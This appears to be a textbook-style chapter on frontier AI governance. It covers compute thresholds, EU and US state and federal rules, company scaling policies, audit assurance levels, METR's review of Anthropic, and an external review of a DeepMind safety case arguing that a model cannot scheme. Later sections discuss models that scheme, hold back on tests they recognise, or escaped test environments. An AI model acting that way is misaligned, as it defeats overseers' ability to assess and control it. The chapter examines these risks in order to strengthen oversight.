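| US federal framework | The director of the National Security Agency designates a "covered frontier model" | None; the developer may offer early access | The model itself, tested on classified benchmarks | Federal agencies | None in the executive order |

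Developers can estimate their compute before training starts. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each *token*, a word or part of a word, in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

That puts it just above the EU threshold but at about an eighth of California's. The calculation is hard to dispute, but it measures size rather than harm. A smaller model trained on specialised biological data could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertising copy. The Commission can deal with such a case by designating a model even if it falls below the threshold.

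### How the EU code gains force

The AI Act states its duties for these models as goals, much as it does for high-risk systems. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission, supplies the detail. Signatories define tiers of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and explain to the Commission why each model stays within that limit. They also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified.

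Signing the code is voluntary, but until a harmonised standard exists, a developer that signs may rely on the code to show compliance with the Act. One that does not sign must show that it has another adequate means of complying. The Commission has told signatories that it will focus on whether they follow the code, and has warned other developers to expect more requests for information. It can also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign therefore has to design its own method and defend it without knowing what the Commission will accept. Aircraft makers face the same choice with DO-178C, and nearly all of them follow the standard.

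Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to prove compliance in another way. The Commission has had the power to fine these developers since 2 August 2026, so the pressure to follow the code should be stronger now than when Meta refused.

The code leaves the hardest choice, how much risk is acceptable, to the developer. UL 4600 does the same for driverless vehicles. The Commission can challenge a weak limit, but it has to find the weakness in a document the developer wrote.

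### Self-written promises with legal force

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The framework covers topics such as risk thresholds, safeguards, security and the use of outside assessors, but the law mostly doesn't specify what the developer must promise on each.

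The framework is enforceable because failing to follow it is itself a violation. Suppose a company's framework states that outside biologists will test every new model before release, and the company skips the test under pressure from a competitor's launch. No California law requires outside biologists, but the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million because the company broke its own published rule. If the company had written that it would "consider outside testing where appropriate", the Attorney General would have almost nothing to enforce.

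The law therefore gives developers a reason to make vague promises, though it sets some limits. A developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can't weaken a promise quietly. It also can't make materially false statements about how well it follows the framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. An authorised FDA change plan binds a manufacturer in a similar way, but the FDA first decides whether the plan is good enough, and nobody in California does that for a developer's framework.

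Detecting a broken promise is also difficult, since outsiders see the framework but not the work behind it. Employees may be the most likely source of evidence, and Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, a law firm's guide, notes that they can sue if they suffer retaliation for whistleblowing. A list of late amendments by the California Legislature shows that lawmakers removed contractors from these protections, cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made risk assessments of internally used models confidential. An earlier version also required annual independent audits, according to the bill-tracking service LegiPlex, but AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, a summary of the law as enacted, lists no audit requirement.

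California's maximum penalty equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. A large developer would probably fear the publicity of a California case more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act now follows the same model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes two tiers of duty, under which large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks. The Act applies to models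 developed, deployed or operating in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a company based in California can still be covered. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The main difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules. It might use this power to define an adequate framework, which would make it harder to rely on vague promises.

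Both the EU code and California's law deal with changes to models mainly through new documents. Signatories to the code update their model reports when their reasons for considering a model safe no longer hold. A California developer publishes a new report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version. These rules suit models that are updated through releases better than systems that learn in operation, which change without a new release.

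### A voluntary federal framework with an implied threat

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order ruled out using its section on this framework to create "mandatory governmental licensing". Anthropic and OpenAI had already been voluntarily submitting models for federal testing since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

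Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, makes much the same argument.

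They have a good case. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and a request from an official who can withdraw your product is hard to decline. But the framework wasn't ready until August, so these events are evidence of how the government used other powers, not of how the framework operates. A company that refused early access might face no consequences, but it has no way to know that beforehand.

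The administration has not published the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people who had heard the framework's contents, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and excludes open models. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement that followed a records lawsuit. Unlike nuclear operators, who can read ONR's principles, many AI developers can't read the rules that might delay their next release. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates argue that Congress needs to see the framework while it drafts legislation.

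A separate accord covers the companies' internal controls. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to four voluntary steps, including an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

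The companies' voluntary commitment gained deadlines in December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form a safety monitoring team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January. Companies may therefore hire auditors a month before there are standards to audit against, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could make the commitment enforceable by adding it to its California framework, since skipping the audit would then break state law.

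### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Company frameworks rest on conditional promises: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will apply certain safeguards before taking the next step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in its April version, shows how this works for biological weapons:

1. **Set the threshold.** A model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat.
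2. **Test the model.** OpenAI runs evaluations to see whether the model has that ability. They can underestimate it if the testers prompt the model badly or give it too few tools.
3. **Apply safeguards.** A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. At the higher "Critical" level, it also needs them during development.
4. **Decide.** An internal group reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision.

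These thresholds are closer to a hazard analysis than a compute limit is, because they describe a route to harm. But the same company sets the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the safeguards. IEC 61508 would let one company do all of this at SIL 1, provided the assessor had no part in the work, but at SIL 4 it calls for an independent organisation to do the assessment.

Some promises are also firmer than others. Companies often revise these documents, so each entry in the table refers to the version from a specific date.

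| Framework | Company's own commitment | Conditional on rivals | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Publish regular risk reports and a safety roadmap | Delay development if it believes that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | Stronger safeguards that it wants every frontier developer to adopt |
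| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Have sufficient safeguards at the "High" and "Critical" levels | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Little, since most of the text concerns OpenAI's own conduct |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) | Review a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a threshold | Its use of some measures may depend on whether others adopt them | Security levels for the whole field |

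Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing if it lacked the required safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 replaced that with the narrower condition in the table and described the roadmap's goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. OpenAI made its own exception conditional on first confirming that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledging the adjustment, and keeping its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

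The argument for such exceptions is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But if three companies each promise to hold back only while the others do, one release without safeguards can loosen all three promises. State law doesn't prevent this, because a company that uses an exception in its published framework is still following the framework.

Companies do sometimes hold back voluntarily. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of needing "very confident safety cases". OpenAI made that decision itself, and no outside assessor had to agree with it or with the decision to resume.

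### Who could stop a release under the pending bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The fourth row in the table is a bill that Anthropic circulated privately, which The Next Web described in October 2026 in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

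| Proposal | Approval before release | Who evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Not required; no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Required | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release | Government evaluators inside the companies |
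| Anthropic's bill, as leaked | Not required; to block a model, the government has to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators who need no licence |

The proposals differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose testers can't tell whether a model would help someone attack a power grid. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer needs approval, so doubt could delay the release. Under Anthropic's bill, the government has to prove its case, so the model would probably be released. Safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main one then before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

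The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment, which matters because a company can use a model in its own research long before customers see it. The regulator could limit how quickly capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI development. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. But most of these measures would start only after 18 months, and a company that releases a model every three months would release six in that time. The Commerce Secretary would, however, have emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

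The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original as a bipartisan bill with duties that vary with the developer's size, independent audits, and uniform national standards meant to prevent a patchwork of state laws. Hashim and colleagues report that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored that version, has not formally signed on to the new one. Only the SAFE AI Act now has supporters from both parties, including just one Republican.

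### Should outside assessment be mandatory?

Supporters of mandatory assessment cite the record of self-reporting. After AI agents escaped their test environments this year, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary company reports "have proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how companies use models internally. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the June order created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory.

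Competition is another argument for binding rules. A company that waits a month for a careful review loses that month to any rival that doesn't. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that race dynamics are driving unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public. A domestic rule that bound every developer in the country would remove the excuse built into the conditional promises. But it wouldn't bind developers abroad, and Trump has used the race with China as a reason to avoid restrictions.

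Opponents warn that officials could abuse the power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government could hold models "hostage for political concessions", for example by asking a company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. It prefers the voluntary tests that developers already accept. The Center for American Progress fears similar abuse under the present system, because the administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. But it concludes that Congress should write clear rules, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

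The second remedy seems better suited to the danger. The events of June happened without any licensing law, so declining to pass one doesn't take the power away from officials. Published criteria and a right of appeal would at least let a company show that an official had exceeded the criteria.

Critics also fear *regulatory capture*, in which an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The federal framework gives them some grounds. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that large developers attended the meetings about the framework and agreed to its terms, while smaller ones don't know which models it covers. Fixed costs can also favour large companies. A $2 million assessment would take 0.4% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but 10% for one earning $20 million.

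California's revenue threshold and the original FRONTIER Act's tiers put the main duties on the largest developers. This protects small companies from the cost of compliance, but it also leaves a small company with a dangerous model mostly outside the rules. A capability threshold would cover that company if someone had tested the model. Developers can also capture voluntary schemes, since a developer that chooses its own auditor, pays for the work and writes the standards already has most of the influence that critics worry about.

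The companies' position is less settled than either camp's. The six that signed the accord have accepted outside auditors in principle, and the accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the signing that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

Another objection is that there may not be enough people who can do the work. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser whom PYMNTS quotes, criticised the administration for starting to vet models without having hired the necessary experts, and called the result "almost vibes-based". This objection has less force against checking whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework, which auditors can already do because they can see in the framework what to look for. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is harder because it needs an agreed limit on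 risk, and neither the EU code nor the state laws set one.

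## Independent review of frontier AI developers

Under the September accord, six companies are due to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. A statement that a company has passed its audit will mean little unless readers know what the auditor saw and how much it relied on the company's word. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scale for this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Two reviews from 2026 help show where current practice falls on that scale. The reviewers in one saw a great deal of confidential data but could publish little of it, while those in the other worked almost entirely from published documents.

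### The four AI Assurance Levels

| Level | Scope and time | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, over a few weeks or months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Standard tests found no glaring problem |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices, over months at least | Some of the models' internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use, and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | The company followed its stated procedures in the areas examined |
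| AAL-3, high | The whole company, over several years | Every model in full, and any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, continuously | Tamper-evident records, the computing hardware, and inspections at short notice | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography | The company is keeping to its commitments, even if it has tried to cheat |

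Suppose a company says that every model its staff use has passed a safety test. At AAL-1, the auditor tests the model it receives and accepts the company's word that there are no others. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and asks staff which models they use, but could miss a model in a team it didn't sample. At AAL-3, the auditor compares the company's total computing with its declared training runs, so a large hidden run would show up as computing that those runs don't account for. At AAL-4, the auditor also checks the hardware, in case the company has falsified those records.

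Higher levels also guard against what Brundage and colleagues call *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor examines one part correctly but draws a false conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might find a company's public chatbot well controlled, while an internal research tool with wider permissions poses more risk. The chatbot's behavior can also change if the company gives it a new tool or loosens a filter, even though its parameters stay the same.

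### How an AAL differs from a SIL

Unlike a SIL, which grades the demands on a system, an AAL grades the confidence that an audit can justify. An auditor could spend years inside a company and conclude, with high assurance, that its safeguards are very poor. "AAL-3" on a report therefore does not by itself show whether the company's models are safe.

The nearest equivalent in IEC 61508 is the table that sets the assessor's minimum independence at each SIL, so that the hazard determines how rigorous the assessment must be. Brundage and colleagues mostly do not specify how the hazard should determine the level of assurance. They recommend that every frontier developer undergo audits at AAL-1 or above, and that the leading companies move to AAL-2 soon. As an illustration, they suggest that the leading companies could include any that in the past year had a system within three months of the state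 of the art. They do not specify which dangers would require AAL-3 or AAL-4, though they think verifying an agreement between the United States and China might require AAL-4.

Cost is one reason not to require the top level everywhere. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels.

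### Why the top two levels are not yet feasible

In January, Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and might be ready for AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought auditors might be ready for AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

Some of the obstacles are technical. To rule out a hidden training run, an auditor needs *compute accounting*, a reliable record of how all the company's chips have been used. Companies would need cryptographic records that prove how they trained each model, and at AAL-4 auditors would also need proof that the hardware reports its activity accurately. Secure environments could let auditors test a model without seeing the company's secrets, and without the company seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute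 have tried one such arrangement, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

The organisational obstacles may be as hard to overcome as the technical ones. AAL-3 calls for several accredited auditors on multi-year contracts, an oversight body that can inspect their work, and funding from outside the company. A company could build better monitoring by itself, but it can't arrange independent funding as easily.

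### Payment, cooling-off periods and expiry

Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's payment should never depend on its findings. They don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work or continued access. They want the field to make progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, before the present one becomes entrenched. They require the money to come from someone other than the developer only at AAL-3 and above. Such funding would give the auditor the financial independence that IEEE 1012 describes.

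Auditors in other fields often limit how much they earn from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of their annual fees. Such a limit is hard to meet with so few frontier developers. An auditor that earned all its fees equally from five of them would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI may have to be higher.

The paper also recommends *cooling-off periods*, which are waiting times for people who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, but it doesn't set a length. If a long wait would exclude too many of the few qualified people, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task but not lead the audit. Lead auditors should hold no direct shares in the developer, and everyone else on the team should disclose theirs. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, which could gain from greater demand for audits, although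 the rules on payment and shares would constrain those organisations.

Each audit finding should state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and should lapse or drop to a lower assurance level when one of them no longer holds. How often auditors return depends on what they are checking. They might examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review its controls after each release or serious incident, and use software to monitor continuously for changes in how a system behaves. A developer and its auditor would still have to agree on how large a change cancels a finding, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this.

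### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier AI models and reviews developers' claims about them. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If models help build their successors, a company could reach dangerous capabilities before outsiders have finished assessing the previous generation.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the work on METR's review of Anthropic at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, with around 15 interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, the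 computing used in each part of training, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

Internal scores for unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could make that argument.

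### How fast is "twice as fast"?

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this index until October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. The newer rate is 1.9 times the older one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

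The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, most of which fit the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The size of the result is therefore less certain than its direction.

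METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Its subjective guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

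### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In the report, METR states that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

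METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are but can't judge what was removed. For example, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. This may be the most important finding for anyone planning safeguards, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

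Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa quotes his view that AI is speeding up research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them on the grounds that the information had commercial value and that rivals could use it to speed up their own research. The second reason can be argued on safety as well as commercial grounds. It would justify withholding the details from the public and rivals, but it is a weaker reason for withholding them from a regulator or a second auditor bound to secrecy.

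### Where the risk report was too low

Anthropic's scaling policy sets an early warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

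In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work, went further. Based on the November assessment and Anthropic's policy, it looked to her as if the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

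The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. METR calculated an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 in October, so a company that had to prove it was below 2 would fail, and so would a regulator that had to prove the company was above 2. The outcome depends on who has to prove what, which a company's own policy can leave vague. The FDA avoids this problem by asking manufacturers to set acceptance criteria before they test a new version.

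METR had disagreed with Anthropic before. In its May review of the company's February risk report, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR (2026) objected in particular to a staff survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

The August report also shows how quickly findings can age. METR published its review 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. If the pace of progress had doubled, Anthropic would have made about 32 weeks of progress at the old rate in that time.

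### Between AAL-1 and AAL-2

METR's assessment has much in common with an AAL-2 audit. It lasted months, and METR interviewed staff, saw internal records and compared a public document with the confidential original. But AAL-2 auditors also examine the models, repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the models they studied are the ones in use. METR mostly analysed figures that Anthropic had produced. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic also removed, partway through the assessment, a check of how it allocated its computing, although the contract had included it. An AAL-2 auditor would normally see records of this allocation.

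The review was also narrower in scope, because METR assessed the speed of research and the related section of the risk report but did not audit Anthropic's safety practices as a whole. METR went further than AAL-2 requires on payment, since it took no money from Anthropic, but it still depends on the company for access. It has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, all of which have provided access and free use of their models. METR could not do much of this work if developers stopped cooperating.

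On 15 October, two weeks before METR finished, Anthropic announced broader terms. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

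These terms are better for METR than a right to redact anything non-public, although the architecture category could still cover a good deal of technical evidence. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous because Anthropic grants this access voluntarily, while a bank can't remove its examiners.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can also request an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and thinks it should at least do so next time.

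### A safety case that a model cannot scheme

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of its main models, can't cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that the model lacks the abilities to act on such goals. It did not try to prove that the model has no such goals, which would be much harder.

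The argument has two branches:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both *stealth* as good as that of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

If both statements are true, the conclusion follows. The argument for the second has some redundancy, because the model needs to lack only one of the abilities. The argument for the first has no such redundancy, so if a model could cause severe harm without great stealth, tests showing that it is not stealthy would not support the conclusion.

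Google DeepMind supported the first branch with published research and its own threat analysis. For the second, it tested the model on stand-in tasks that required the relevant abilities in controlled settings, and cited the model's poor results as evidence.

### How the outside reviewers worked

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six people from the AI governance group Arcadia Impact, the nonprofit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. This was not much less time than METR spent at Anthropic, but the reviewers had almost no inside access. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

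The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then checked its scope and logic, modelled the system, and worked out how it could cause harm. Two members each took one branch of the case, listed every reason to doubt each step, and criticised the other's list. Finally, the team weighed the evidence and wrote counter-cases, arguing as persuasively as it could that the conclusion was false.

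To weigh a test result, they asked how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In an invented example, an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the model then fails a test for it. A model without the ability would fail 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, the assessor's estimate falls to about 1%. But if it would fail 30% of the time, because the testers gave it poor instructions or it recognised the test and held back, the estimate falls only to

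(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 7%.

The two reviewers who tried this found it a useful discipline, though the results were not directly useful.

### What the safety case left out

The reviewers praised the case for its clear argument and unusually open account of its weaknesses, and commended the company for publishing its tests. Their main criticisms were about what surrounds the argument.

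The case doesn't define the deployed system, so a reader can't tell whether "the model" means the language model alone or also its memory, tools and safety filters. The setting is also unclear. The case covers "internal deployment", which could mean one research team or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls services such as Search and Android. By contrast, the safety case for the driverless vehicle in Hall 3 specified one room and one speed limit. Without such limits, nobody can check whether the company gathered its evidence under the right conditions.

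The case also lacks an estimate of the remaining risk. The reviewers found no published hazard analysis, risk reduction target or estimate of residual failures, and no definition of "severe harm". In a separate paper, Google DeepMind had written that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that, until society agrees, the developer must define what its own case covers. They set their own threshold at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They then applied the three scales used to determine an ASIL. They rated severity as high, exposure as potentially high across Google, and controllability as uncertain, which suggested that the system needs very rigorous engineering.

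The third gap is the lack of triggers for re-evaluation. Google DeepMind tests its models at regular intervals. According to the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that later models will stay below the dangerous level until the next round of tests. The reviewers considered this inadequate because the case depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and the developer is actively working to improve some of them to make its AI products more useful. They wanted the case to state which observations would invalidate it. This is harder without a system definition. For example, adding long-term memory might greatly increase a model's awareness of its situation, but if the case never specified whether the system had a memory, nobody can say whether the addition would invalidate it.

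The reviewers also challenged the first branch of the argument, which assumes that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. They gave two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

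The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold. Both incidents show that one approved change can do enormous damage before anyone reacts, but because they were accidents, they don't show that a saboteur would have escaped notice. A model with access to such a system might only need to make a harmful change look routine.

How much these gaps matter depends on what the case was for. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it in deciding to deploy the model or had published it only as exploratory research. A case that supports a release has to define the system, though an exploratory paper can reasonably leave it undefined. Some of the missing analyses may exist inside the company. An AAL-2 auditor could have asked for them, but the reviewers could only establish that they had not been published.

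### What developers accept

METR saw confidential evidence that readers can't check. The review of the Google DeepMind case used mostly public documents, so others can test its objections, but it couldn't show what the company had left out.

Developers increasingly accept outside review in principle. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and relies on them to publish reasoned conclusions. It also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

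Companies still control most of the terms of independent review. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually negotiate a separate confidential contract for each review and can influence its timing, scope and publication. Sometimes the public doesn't learn who the evaluator was. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for testing models before release, and evaluators have begun to write standard terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient reviewer. The EU code already expects signatories to use outside evaluators in many cases, so more of these contracts are likely.

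Developers worry that an auditor who works for several of them could carry secrets from one to another. Companies buying other companies face a similar problem and often use "clean teams", who see the target's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. AI auditors could work the same way, but this would take up more of the few people qualified to audit.

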